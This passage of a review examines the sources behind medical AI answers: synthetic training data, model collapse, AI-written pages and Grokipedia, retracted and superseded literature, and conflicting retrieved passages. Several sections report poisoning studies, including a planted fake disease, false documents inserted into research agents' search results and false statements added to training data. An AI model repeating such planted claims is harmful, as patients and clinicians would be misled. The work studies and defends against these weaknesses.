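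Developers usually filter the examples first, most often by a vote. The model that wrote a question answers it several more times, and the software keeps the question if the original answer matches the majority. This removes occasional slips but few of the mistakes that the model makes consistently. If the model gives a certain wrong answer one time in ten, an example containing it passes a vote of five independent new answers less than 1% of the time. If the model gives that answer four times in five, the example passes 94% of the time. Li and colleagues make the same point without the arithmetic. They also had the small model check its questions against the official definitions after writing them. This gave a lower average score (64.5%) than putting the definition in the prompt beforehand (68.1%), because the model was poor at spotting subtle contradictions.

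Errors in synthetic data are common enough to matter. *DR.EHR* (2025), which presents a search tool for health records, used a model to list the diseases, procedures and drugs mentioned or implied in each piece of a patient's notes. A medical student checked 831 of these items and confirmed 709, or 85%. Most of the rest were irrelevant, which is probably less harmful than a wrong dose. *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (2026), a survey, describes more worrying errors, invented contraindications and treatments that don't fit the case, which pass checks on fluency because they read smoothly. If the test questions are also synthetic, they may not reveal that the trained model does badly on real clinical text.

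#### Coverage, privacy and cost

Despite all this, there are good reasons to use synthetic data, and in some fields, most clearly rare diseases, there is no realistic alternative. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026) describes a model whose developers had real cases for only 3.5% of ultra-rare diseases, which affect fewer than one person in a million. Synthetic case histories raised this to 32.8%, and the model's diagnoses improved, with similar results on three outside datasets. The survey of clinical communication warns that rare conditions are also the hardest to write about faithfully, because the model writing the text has seen the fewest examples of them. The rare-disease team reduced that risk by basing its synthetic cases on entries in Orphanet, a reference database, but could not write cases for diseases without the necessary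 entries.

Languages and countries with little medical text have a similar problem. *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (2026) started with 178 official treatment protocols, very little text for training a model, and used a model to rewrite them as paraphrases, encyclopedia-style articles, and questions with answers. For an Arabic chatbot, *Scaling Arabic Medical Chatbots Using Synthetic Data* (2025) added 80,000 synthetic dialogues between patients and doctors to 20,000 real ones. This improved the results, but how much depended on which model had written the dialogues. The real dialogues came from social media and medical forums, so they were not necessarily medically accurate either.

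Privacy is another reason to use synthetic text, since a hospital may be unable to send patient records to an outside company. Li and colleagues designed their method so that a small model on the hospital's own computers could do all the writing. Generating questions this way also costs much less than paying doctors to write thousands of them with explanations. Doctors' time may be better spent at the start of the process. *MeditronFO* (2026) gave a model one complete clinical guideline at a time and had it write ten patient cases that could be answered from that guideline alone. Four clinicians reviewed early examples and rewrote the instructions before the model produced the full set. They did not need to read every question, and anyone who doubts one can check it against its source guideline, which is impossible with a passage from MedGENIE.

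### Repeated training and the loss of rare findings

*MedPsy* and *SAGE* use a model's text once, to train another model. Results get worse when this process repeats, with each model trained on the previous model's output. Researchers call this decline model collapse.

Rare findings can disappear from AI-written text even when the model makes no mistakes. Suppose one chest X-ray report in a thousand mentions a certain rare finding, and a model that has learned this rate perfectly writes 1,000 new reports. The chance that none of them mentions the finding is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. If the next model trains only on those reports, it cannot recover the finding. If the reports do mention it, the next model still runs the same kind of risk, and after four rounds the chance that the finding has disappeared is about 69%. Real models lose rare findings faster, because they tend to favour common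 wording and so mention rare things less often than they occur.

He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) carried out the main medical experiments on training AI with AI-written text, in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*. They trained GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, on real radiology reports and had it write synthetic ones. They then trained a fresh copy of the original GPT-2 only on the synthetic reports, and repeated the process for four rounds. Each round started from a fresh copy, so any decline came from the data. The vocabulary of the reports fell from about 12,000 words to about 200. By the fourth round, masses, nodules and fractures had disappeared from the sampled reports, which mentioned little apart from a few common conditions.

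In another test, the model wrote discharge instructions for intensive care patients. The useful content, such as how to take medicines, when to come back and which symptoms need urgent help, fell by 85%. Two physicians also edited 100 discharge summaries until they were fit for use. They rewrote 57% of the text from the model trained on real summaries and 88% of the text from the last two rounds. The model was poor to begin with, so these results are better evidence of the direction of change than of what a hospital would see with a good model.

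The most worrying result concerns chest X-rays. The model received the same real images in every round, and only the reports it learned from were synthetic. The share of reports with no acute finding when the patient had a serious condition rose from 13.3% to 40.3%. Even with real images, the model drifted towards a standard reassuring text.

Some of the other figures in this part of the study conflict. In one place, the detection of collapsed lungs falls from 82% to 30%. In another, the final model labels 95.2% of all images as showing a collapsed lung and also labels 95.2% as normal. The combined safety score falls by 55% in one passage and by 70% in another. The general decline appears across several datasets and is believable, but the exact numbers are unreliable.

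The researchers repeated the test with Qwen3-8B, a much newer model, on 1,000 notes about glaucoma patients. The vocabulary more than tripled, but the new words were mostly irrelevant, and the terms that distinguish one type of glaucoma from another became 78.5% less frequent. A developer who measured only the variety of the text would have missed this loss.

#### How much real text is enough

He and colleagues also tried three remedies on GPT-2. Generating more synthetic reports, 25,000 instead of 5,000 by the last round, made the problem worse. The other two remedies were mixing real reports into every round and keeping only the synthetic reports most similar to real ones.

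The researchers measured the results partly by perplexity, which is lower when a model gives real text a higher probability. It started at about 5. After four rounds on purely synthetic text it was 211.5, but it was 8.2 with 25% real reports, 6.8 with 50% and 6.2 with 75%. The researchers recommend at least 50–75% real data, although the first 25% gave nearly all the improvement in perplexity. The vocabulary results support their recommendation better, because with 25% real reports the model's output still shrank to 43 different words, or 93 with filtering.

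Training models repeatedly on AI-written text alone is an extreme case, and the researchers say that contamination may be slower in practice. Developers normally keep their old data and add to it. Slow contamination could happen in medical records without anyone deciding on it. He and colleagues cite a figure of 31.5% for the share of US hospitals already using generative AI in clinical work, and notes drafted by a model look the same in the record as notes typed by a doctor. They want hospitals to tag AI-written text permanently so that developers can tell how much of their training data was written by people.

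### AI-written pages in search results

Web pages are rarely labelled as AI-generated. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) counted how many of the pages cited by four AI search tools were AI-generated. For health questions, the share was 7.6% for Microsoft's Copilot, 3.6% for Gemini, 2.7% for Perplexity and 2.3% for ChatGPT. AI text is difficult to recognise, so the differences between products are probably more reliable than the shares themselves.

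Perplexity's AI-generated health sources were often posts on Reddit, a discussion site. Those of Gemini and ChatGPT included pages on nih.gov, the site of the US National Institutes of Health, which also hosts the journal archive PubMed Central. Some of these pages may therefore be journal articles written with AI, although the audit's figures aren't enough to tell. A whitelist of trusted sites that included nih.gov would accept all of these pages.

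DeVerna and colleagues point out that AI can cheaply put medical advice into plain language and translate it into many languages, which helps people whom ordinary health leaflets don't reach. They are concerned that a public health agency that used to check a few leaflets cannot check millions of versions. Companies that sell unproven remedies can produce pages just as cheaply. The European Union's AI Act requires providers to mark AI output in a machine-readable form, and DeVerna's team want similar rules for medical content everywhere. A search tool could use these marks to exclude or demote pages, unless the publisher has removed them.

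### Grokipedia

Grokipedia, which Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025 as a rival to Wikipedia, is the largest collection of AI-written reference pages. It has over six million articles (DiResta and Robertson, *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, 2026). Grok, xAI's chatbot, writes the articles, and readers can only suggest changes. By early 2026, Grok was making most of the suggestions as well as approving them, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026).

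Much of the text in Grokipedia, an AI encyclopedia, comes from Wikipedia. Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, compared nearly all of Grokipedia with Wikipedia and found it highly derivative, but with many more citations to sources that Wikipedia's editors consider unreliable. Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Selective divergence between Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles*, matched 17,790 articles and found that Grokipedia's were longer, with fewer references per word. Most of these articles were not medical, but the sourcing matters for medicine too. *Epistemic Substitution* (2025) compared 200 core topics and reports that Grokipedia cited a smaller share of academic sources than Wikipedia in 88% of the pairs. An AI encyclopedia could follow Wikipedia's strict rule on medical sources, but Grokipedia's sourcing moves away from it.

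Grokipedia's fact-checking is also weak. In *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, the journalist Bill Adair (2026) found 32 errors in his own entry, which was labelled "fact-checked by Grok". A second entry merged him with a baseball player of the same name. Confusing two drugs with similar names in the same way could injure someone. The Journal, an Irish news site, reports that the Guardian and Wired found text on Grokipedia that partly attributed the spread of HIV to pornography. That text has apparently since been removed.

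Corrections to AI-written text can stop altogether. DiResta and Robertson found no changes to article text after 24 April 2026, and 13,002 suggestions were waiting when they published in August. Updates resumed in late September, according to Adair. A safety warning that a regulator issued in May would therefore have been missing for at least four months. Wikipedia has taken longer than that to add some drug warnings, but anyone who noticed that one was missing could have added it.

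Whether this affects health answers depends on how often chatbots cite Grokipedia. *Wikipedia vs Grokipedia*, an analysis by the search-marketing firm Ahrefs, reports about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia in AI answers and 25 million of Wikipedia. DiResta and Robertson use these counts. Most of the Grokipedia citations came from ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. These figures cover all subjects, and there seems to be no published count for health questions alone.

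Indirect evidence suggests that Grokipedia rarely appears in answers to common health questions. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Concern Grows as ChatGPT References Musk’s Grokipedia in Factual Answers* reports that ChatGPT cited Grokipedia nine times when the Guardian gave it just over a dozen queries. The citations appeared in answers about obscure topics, such as Iranian institutions, but not in answers about the HIV/AIDS epidemic. An analyst quoted in beSpacific's *ChatGPT isn’t the only chatbot pulling answers from Elon Musk’s Grokipedia* says it is used mostly for "non-sensitive queries" such as definitions. In Jacques and colleagues' audit of ChatGPT's health citations, Wikipedia was the only encyclopedia cited.

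That audit used common questions, for which the Mayo Clinic and many others have pages. Very rare diseases and unusual supplements are more like the obscure topics in the Guardian's test, with few good pages for a search to find. Nobody seems to have tested how often Grokipedia turns up for questions about them.

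## False, withdrawn and outdated material in each source

Grokipedia publishes text that no human editor has approved, so its errors are unsurprising. Journals and government agencies check what they publish, but wrong material still gets in and can stay for years. An AI system that searches these sources may repeat an error and cite a reputable source for it.

### The invention of bixonimania

In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eye disease called bixonimania. As she explains in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she wanted to show her students how text on the web ends up in a chatbot's answers. After consulting physicians and patients about how to limit harm, her team mentioned the disease in two blog posts and put two fake papers on the preprint server Preprints.org.

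The first paper, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), went online on 26 April, eleven days after submission. Its abstract describes a rare condition that turns the eyelids pink, suggests a link to blue light and puts the prevalence at about 1 in 90,000. The second, *Bixonimania* (2024), followed on 6 May. It describes a purported randomised trial in which blue light changed the colour of the skin around the eyes.

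Anyone who read either paper in full would have known it was a hoax. The first calls its 92% accuracy impressive because "this entire paper is made up". Its acknowledgements include a professor at The Starfleet Academy, for the use of her lab on the USS Enterprise. The second reports recruiting "fifty made-up individuals". Both list the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation as a funder. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates roughly as "lying loser".

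The abstracts are less obviously fake. A specialist could have noticed that both put blue light at 500 to 700 nanometres, which is green to red, or that the second mentions skin types Q and Z on a scale that runs from I to VI. But neither abstract says that the disease is invented. A corpus of only titles and abstracts, like the PubMed one that Xiong's team built, would leave out the sentences in the full papers that say so.

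Drawing on a report that Nature published in April 2026, Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* describes chatbots' answers about the invented disease, bixonimania. In April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Google's Gemini attributed it to excessive exposure to blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. Some of the questions named the disease, and others asked about discoloured eyelids.

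Osmanovic Thunström also tried describing only the symptoms, such as pink eyelids. The chatbot first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. It suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled out the more likely causes and mentioned long hours in front of a screen.

She presents the experiment mainly as a lesson about training data, much of which comes from Common Crawl, a large public copy of the web. But the earliest answers probably came from live searches that found the blog posts or the preprint, because training and releasing a model takes months and the first preprint had been online for less than a week at the end of April. An operator can drop such pages from a search immediately.

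Human authors then made the disease look more credible. In November 2024 the peer-reviewed journal Cureus published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, a study of dark circles under the eyes in 250 patients in India. In the discussion section, Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra called bixonimania "an emerging form" of the condition and gave a reference for it. According to Osmanovic Thunström, chatbots then treated the disease as better established. The article is in PubMed Central, which most lists of trusted medical sites would include.

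Cureus retracted the article on 30 March 2026, sixteen months after publishing it. The notice, *Retraction* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2026), attributes the retraction to three irrelevant references, one to a fictitious disease, and adds that the authors disagree with the decision. The server withdrew the second preprint on 10 April 2026, three days after Nature's report and nearly two years after posting it. The notice, *Withdrawn* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024), describes the content as fabricated.

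Automatic checks would have done little here. A filter against blogs and preprints would have kept bixonimania out only until November 2024, when it appeared in a journal. A retraction feed, a regularly updated list of withdrawn papers, would have flagged nothing until spring 2026. A date check would also have flagged nothing, because the documents were all recent. Requiring several sources to agree would have failed because Osmanovic Thunström deliberately planted the word in several places. Reading the cited preprint in full would have worked, but the authors and reviewers at Cureus evidently didn't do it.

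The experiment shows that chatbots can repeat a hoax but doesn't measure how often they do. Unlike most false claims, bixonimania had no genuine pages to contradict the fake ones. Since Nature's report, searches can find plenty of pages that identify the hoax, and several chatbots have corrected their answers.

### How often AI systems flag retracted papers

A journal retracts a paper when its editors no longer stand behind it, whether because of an honest mistake, faked data or something else. The paper usually stays online with a notice attached, but copies made before the retraction lack the notice.

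Models that answer from their weights rarely identify retracted papers. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three open models the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted papers from many fields and asked them, without web access, whether each had been retracted. Thelwall made the test as easy as possible by choosing papers that had drawn wide attention on social media and had been retracted at least nine months before the models' training data ended. OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B identified 29 of the 161 (18%), Google's Gemma 3 27B identified 25 (16%) and DeepSeek R1 identified 19 (12%).

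All three models identified the same 14 retracted papers, when about 0.5 would be expected by chance, so they were not guessing at random. When given titles and abstracts, they wrongly called unretracted papers retracted in only 28 of nearly 49,000 answers. But the reasons they gave for retractions were often wrong.

When a model wrongly said a paper had not been retracted, it often explained that the text it received did not mention a retraction. Thelwall's comparison set accidentally included three retracted papers whose titles began with "RETRACTED:", and models given the full text flagged them in eight of nine cases. This suggests that models have a good chance of recognizing a retraction if the corpus keeps this label.

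Models can't reliably tell from a paper's content that it should be retracted. When Thelwall asked them to look for clear errors in published articles, the models reported errors in 58% to 100% of the articles they judged, depending on the model and journal. That is too many for anyone to use these reports to pick out the bad papers.

Products that can search the web do only slightly better. *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, 2026) tested nine free tools between June and September 2025 on 15 retracted papers, the ten most cited and the five most recently retracted. Five questions about each paper asked the tool to give an overview of the topic, find relevant articles, summarize the paper, say whether it was retracted, and explain why. The table shows how many of the 15 papers each tool handled correctly on all five questions, and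 how many appeared in its topic overviews without a warning.

| Tool | All five answers correct | In an overview without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 |

The first column reflects strict scoring, in which a paper failed if any of its five answers was wrong, and describing a retracted paper as "heavily criticized" counted as wrong. The second column is more relevant to a clinician, because someone who asks for an overview has no reason to ask about retractions.

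The three tools at the bottom are the ones made for researchers. Labenbacher and colleagues suspect that several of them use fixed databases that their owners do not regularly check against PubMed. The team tested OpenEvidence separately because it covers only health literature. It did well on topic overviews but poorly when asked which papers were retracted. The tests used 2025 versions, and newer ones may search more thoroughly.

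Two other tests found that systems use retracted work. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) describes a test in which ChatGPT 4o-mini wrote 6,510 quality reports on 217 retracted or questionable papers and never mentioned a problem with any of them. In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, researchers asked one question based on each of 93 retracted stem cell papers. ChatGPT drew on retracted work in 74 answers, Grok 3 in 53 and DeepSeek in one. DeepSeek's count may be low because it failed to find the papers.

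Retractions are easy to look up. Crossref, the organisation that registers identifiers for journal articles, distributes the Retraction Watch database, which lists them. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, drew 400 retracted papers at random from that database. OpenAlex, an open index of research, contained 397 of them and marked 392 as retracted. A tool that checked every reference against such an index before showing it would catch nearly all retracted papers. Human authors miss the flags too, since other papers still cited 212 of the 397 a year or more after the retraction.

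A retraction feed doesn't flag a bad paper until its journal acts, and it doesn't flag claims repeated in other documents. Thelwall notes that some Wikipedia pages rely on retracted papers. Retraction lists wouldn't flag those pages. A retraction also doesn't always mean the findings are wrong. In Gracia's count, 11% of the retraction notices cited plagiarism and 10% cited duplicate publication.

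*Dead Science Walking* proposes scoring AI research tools on this:

score = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning) / (all citations used as support)

A tool with one unflagged retracted paper among 500 supporting citations would score 0.998. According to the proposal, retractions are so rare that a tool that never checks for them could score about that well across all of PubMed. The score is informative only on topics where retracted papers are common.

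### Guidelines that a newer version has replaced

In 2016 the US Preventive Services Task Force recommended low-dose aspirin to prevent a first heart attack or stroke in people aged 50 to 59 at raised risk. In 2022 it replaced this with advice that people aged 40 to 59 at raised risk decide individually and that people aged 60 or over not start taking it. A passage from the 2016 version matches a question about aspirin as well as one from the 2022 version does. A filter for trusted publishers would accept the old passage, and a retraction feed would not include it because nobody retracted it.

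There seems to be no good count of how often medical chatbots cite superseded guidelines. The closest experiment is Gracia's, on European Union law, where the original text of an act stays online after the EU has published a correction. Five models answered 59 questions about corrected passages without being given any documents. Of the 295 answers, 127 gave one version or the other, and 57 of those (45%) gave the uncorrected one. Only one answer stated that the model did not know.

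Gracia then showed the same models both passages and asked which one applied. They chose the corrected text 53% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. The four larger models mostly picked whichever passage came second. When each passage carried its date and a label marking it as the original or the correction, those four chose correctly in 99–100% of cases, while the smallest, Mistral 7B, did so in 65%.

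These results call for caution because Gracia co-founded a company that sells related tools, an AI model did nearly all the reading and classifying, and several of the study's quality controls failed. A "correction" label also makes the question easy. Still, the gap between 53% and 99% is large, and a guideline library could easily store a date and status with every passage.

A system can't rely on dates alone, because the newest guideline may come from another country. It also needs a record, which someone must keep up to date, of which document replaced which. If a corpus contains only the 2016 aspirin advice, a date check can at best warn the reader that it is old.

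### Official pages that change

In November 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) rewrote its page on vaccines and autism, which had stated that vaccines do not cause autism. The CDC now called that statement "not an evidence-based claim", arguing that studies had not ruled out a link with infant vaccines. It kept the old heading but added an asterisk. Large studies in several countries have found no link, and the rewrite did not follow any new finding of one.

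The usual checks would accept the new version. A whitelist would normally include cdc.gov, a retraction feed covers papers but not web pages, and a date check would select the newer text. Splitting the page into passages could add to the confusion, since one passage might contain the old heading and another the text that contradicts it. A model trained before November 2025 and answering without a search would be more likely to give the well-supported answer.

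An operator could catch such a change by keeping earlier copies of the pages it relies on and having a clinician review any important difference. Software can detect changed wording, but someone has to judge whether new evidence justifies the change. Most changes to health pages are ordinary updates, so reviewing them would take time.

The problem is worse for a chatbot that uses only one government's pages. On 29 September 2026 the White House launched America.gov with the promise of "simple answers only from official government sources". In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, Gounder (2026), a physician and CBS News correspondent, asked it 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other subjects and found that it got some things right and others wrong. Its health answers cite agencies run by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., including the CDC.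 Restricting a chatbot to official pages keeps out stem cell clinics and blogs, but it also keeps out sources that could contradict an error in those pages.

A chatbot's answers can also change when its sources do not. The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reports that America.gov at first contradicted some of President Trump's claims, including that he won the 2020 election. Within about two days it had stopped answering certain political questions. The report doesn't cover health questions, but an operator could limit answers to those just as quickly, and checking the cited pages would not reveal the change.

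### Disputed claims in training data

Retracted papers and rewritten web pages also end up in models' training data. In *Diagnosing our datasets*, Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025) searched three large public training corpora, Dolma, C4 and RedPajama, for 12 disputed or debunked medical claims. For each claim, they collected documents in which its two key terms, such as "vaccines" and "autism", appeared close together. GPT-4o then classified a sample of up to 100 of them as supporting the claim, opposing it or doing neither.

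The table shows seven of the claims. Each percentage is the share of documents supporting the claim among those that took a side, and the last column gives the estimated number of supporting documents in Dolma.

| Claim | Dolma | C4 | RedPajama | Supporting documents in Dolma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnet therapy helps arthritis | 66% | 95% | 54% | 330 |
| Fluoride in water raises cancer risk | 61% | 75% | 56% | 5,000 |
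| Gerson therapy, a strict diet, treats cancer | 52% | 50% | 57% | 7,200 |
| Antiperspirant causes breast cancer | 43% | 54% | 47% | 1,800 |
| Vaccines cause autism | 31% | 44% | 25% | 46,000 |
| Ivermectin treats Covid-19 | 30% | none | 35% | 27,000 |
| Vaccines contain microchips | 4% | 4% | 10% | 330 |

C4 has no figure for ivermectin because its text predates the pandemic.

The number of false pages seems to matter less than how many pages contradict them. Dolma has about 140 times as many documents supporting the vaccine–autism claim as the magnet claim, but it also has far more that refute it. None of the three models trained on these corpora denied the claims about magnets or fluoride. In two of the models, false answers tracked the share of documents supporting a claim more closely than their number. This evidence is suggestive at best, because it covers only 12 claims and the samples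 are small.

The wording of the question mattered too. When Jia's team asked four general models whether there was any evidence for a claim, 85% of the answers denied it and 10% supported it. When the question assumed that the claim was true, as in "How does chelation therapy treat cancer?", denials fell to 54% and support rose to 31%. Models with extra medical training supported the claim more often on the first kind of question (17%) and slightly less often on the second (27%). All the models were small or old by current standards, so these rates probably overstate the problem in today's chatbots.

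Most of the text supporting disputed claims came from commercial health sites, personal blogs and news articles, and very little came from peer-reviewed research. Filtering by type of site could therefore remove much of it, but would also remove ordinary language that a medical model needs. For example, 56% of the Dolma documents where "BM" stands for breast milk came from patient forums. Standard filters target profanity and hate speech and are not designed to detect false medical claims in polite prose.

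Limiting a training corpus to scientific papers would not remove the retracted ones. Gracia searched for 38,422 retracted papers in peS2o, the scientific part of Dolma, and estimated that it contained about 12,200 of them, including nearly half of those in health and biology. For 79% of the retracted papers in a checked sample, nothing in the corpus mentioned the retraction. Developers could find most of them before training by matching titles against Retraction Watch, as Gracia did. But Gracia did not show that errors in the corpora caused the models' wrong answers. A model trained on uncorrected legal texts was no more likely to prefer the errors than the model it was built from.

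Jia and colleagues cite a 2025 Nature Medicine study, led by Daniel Alber, which found that adding a very small proportion of false medical text to a model's training data made it more likely to give harmful answers. A filter that removes most false pages may therefore still leave enough to cause harm.

Correcting a model afterwards may not fully work either. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained models on false statements about capital cities and had them play a game that depended on those facts. Some models still favoured the right capital when asked directly but made wrong choices in the game. Further training on true statements restored the direct answers but did not correct all of the choices. The experiment did not test medical facts, but if the same holds for them, a model could correctly deny that fluoride causes cancer and still be influenced by the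 claim when it advises a patient on toothpaste.

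## What a model does when its sources disagree

If a patient asks about a missed warfarin tablet, the search may return both the NHS page, which advises skipping it, and the Mayo Clinic leaflet, which seems to allow taking it. A plain RAG system has no way to choose between them, because its search scores each passage by how closely it matches the question, regardless of who wrote it. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024) point out in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* that an unreliable source can therefore dominate the results just by matching the question well.

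*ConflictRAG* (2026) gives the example of a search on vitamin D that returns a 2010 guideline recommending 400 units and a 2020 one recommending 600 to 800. A conventional system passes both to the model without flagging the conflict.

In *Contradictions in Context*, Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues (2025) measured how contradictory sources affect answers about medicines. They asked five open models six standard questions, such as how to use a drug and what its side effects are, about each of 1,476 medicines regulated in Australia. The models answered from PubMed abstracts, and the team compared the answers with the official patient leaflets. Contradictory abstracts reduced the overlap in wording by 18.2% on average. Overlap is a crude measure because a correct answer in different words scores badly. The most contradictory abstracts may also have been less relevant.

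### False advice in hospital notes and on Reddit

In February 2026 The Lancet Digital Health published a study of whether models accept false medical advice more often in some kinds of text than in others. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* describes the design. Two physicians inserted one invented recommendation into each of a set of real hospital discharge notes. Physicians also picked 140 health myths from more than 760 forum posts, and the team added a set of short invented cases. The researchers asked 20 models to identify incorrect or fabricated information in each text and counted how often a model accepted the false claim. They then repeated the test with ten kinds of faulty argument attached to the claims, which made more than 3.4 million runs. (Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, a press release from the researchers' own institution, mentions nine models and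 over a million prompts, perhaps from an earlier version of the study.)

Dennstädt reports in *Medical False Statements* that the models accepted the false claim in 46.1% of the discharge notes but only 8.9% of the Reddit posts. Acceptance was also low for the invented cases. Models with fewer than 10 billion weights accepted more than 45% of the claims on average, while those with more than 30 billion usually accepted less than 25%. GPT-4o accepted 10.6%.

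Eyal Klang, one of the study's leaders, concluded that what matters for these models is "less whether a claim is correct than how it is written". The gap between 46.1% and 8.9% is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the notes and the posts contained different claims. One note advised cold milk for a patient with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus, while one Reddit myth recommended rectal garlic. Myths on Reddit have usually attracted rebuttals, which a model may have seen in training, but nobody has rebutted a sentence that a physician made up for the study. The invented sentence also sat in a long note that was otherwise genuine. The models rarely accepted false claims in the clinical scenarios that physicians invented, so clinical wording alone can't explain the result.

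Comparing the arguments attached to a claim gives better evidence, because the claim itself stayed the same. Models accepted a claim more often when the prompt added that a senior clinician had confirmed it, but acceptance fell by almost 20 percentage points when the prompt added that many people supported it.

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, tested the effect of style more cleanly, though on general research tasks instead of medical ones. For each of 100 tasks, a model wrote documents that all argued for the same false conclusion. The documents varied in style (research papers, blogs, news stories or social media posts) and in the authority of the institution they named (high, medium or low). The team then inserted them into the search results of research agents, which are programs that search many times and write a long report.

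No report endorsed the false conclusion without a planted document, but 54.7% did on average with one. The rate was 61.0% when the planted document was a paper, 53.0% for a blog, 44.0% for a news story and 37.5% for a post. It also fell from 61.0% for high-authority institutions to 46.2% for low-authority ones. So style matters, but a paper was only about 1.6 times as persuasive as a post, whereas the Lancet study's discharge notes were about five times as persuasive as its Reddit posts. Much of the gap in the Lancet study probably came from the claims themselves.

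The models could spot the false documents. Zhu's team kept a document only if five models with web search had each judged it misleading, and three of those models also ran the agents that endorsed the documents' conclusions. Evidently, a model that catches a false claim when asked to check it can still miss it in the middle of a long task. Instructions to verify everything, and a second agent that checked the finished report, made these endorsements less frequent but did not eliminate them.

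### Retrieved text against training

A retrieved passage can also contradict what the model learned in training. *HealthContradict* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2025) contains 920 test items built from 81 yes-or-no health questions, such as whether coffee can help with weight loss. Each item pairs a question with two documents that give opposite answers, and scientific evidence shows which is right. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from four models, depending on what they were given to read.

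| Model | No document | Correct one | Wrong one | Both, correct first | Both, wrong first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.5 | 97.5 | 64.5 | 94.5 | 81.1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 80.2 | 95.5 | 42.3 | 83.3 | 78.8 |
| Meditron3-8B | 82.4 | 91.1 | 60.8 | 79.6 | 79.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.9 | 70.0 | 37.8 | 59.6 | 54.4 |

A wrong document lowered GPT-4.1-mini's score by 38 points, so the model often dropped a correct answer it could give unaided. This is partly because the prompt told the models to answer from the document. GPT-4o still answered correctly almost two-thirds of the time when given a wrong document. The correct answer is "no" for 73.5% of the items, so a program that always answered "no" would have scored nearly as well as GPT-4o did without documents.

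GPT-4o scored more than 13 points higher when the correct document came first than when the same two documents were in the opposite order. In Gracia's test with corrected and uncorrected legal texts, most models picked whichever passage came second, so no single position for the best source will work for every model.

Meditron3-8B is Llama 3.1 8B with extra medical training, and it did much better than Llama with every combination of documents. The same training lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score with wrong documents from 54.7% to 41.5%. In the Lancet study, several medically trained models also did considerably worse than GPT-4o.

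### Government sources and repeated claims

Models take some account of a passage's source if it is named. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models pairs of tables that disagreed about a fictional person, building or event, so the models could not rely on their training. All 13 favoured the version with a named source over the one without. Most favoured a government agency over a newspaper, and either over a private person or a social media user.

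Repetition reversed this. When the prompt showed the social media version twice and the government version once, all 13 models moved towards the social media version, even if both copies were attributed to the same user. The average shift was about 30 percentage points. When a single copy of the table was attributed to two different users, the shift was only about 6 points, so repeating the text had much more effect than adding a second user.

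Medical search results often contain repeated text. Clinics copy each other's leaflets, AI encyclopedias copy Wikipedia, and a system that splits pages into overlapping passages can show the model the same sentence twice. Schuster's team found that telling the models to ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough. Retraining one small model reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79%. The models had to choose an answer without reasoning first, so a current model that reasons at length might do better.

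### Sorting by type of evidence

One remedy is to rank passages by the kind of evidence they contain as well as by similarity. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Med-R²*, built a system that does this in steps. An ordinary search and a first reranker choose the passages most relevant to the question. The system then gives each document an evidence level from 1, the most credible, to 9. If two documents contain conflicting facts, it removes the one with the lower standing. It scores the rest with this formula:

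score = h × g × (1 + αu)

The term h is 10 minus the evidence level, so it runs from 9 for the best evidence down to 1. The term g measures how well the type of document suits the question. For example, a question about a procedure needs a description of steps more than a definition. The term u measures how much the document improves a small model's answer, and α sets the weight of u. If two documents tie on g and u, one at level 1 scores nine times as high as one at level 9.

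*From Evidence-Based Medicine to Knowledge Graph* (2026) notes that people set this scale by hand. The gap between levels 1 and 2 is the same as the gap between levels 8 and 9, although nothing shows that the differences in accuracy are also equal.

Adding the reranker to a plain RAG system raised the average score of Llama 3.1 8B on five question sets from 48.4% to 56.3%, and that of the 70B version from 70.6% to 75.1%. Qwen2.5-32B gained only one point. The reranker applies all three criteria at once, so the experiment doesn't show how much the evidence level contributed. The team also didn't select questions for disagreement between sources.

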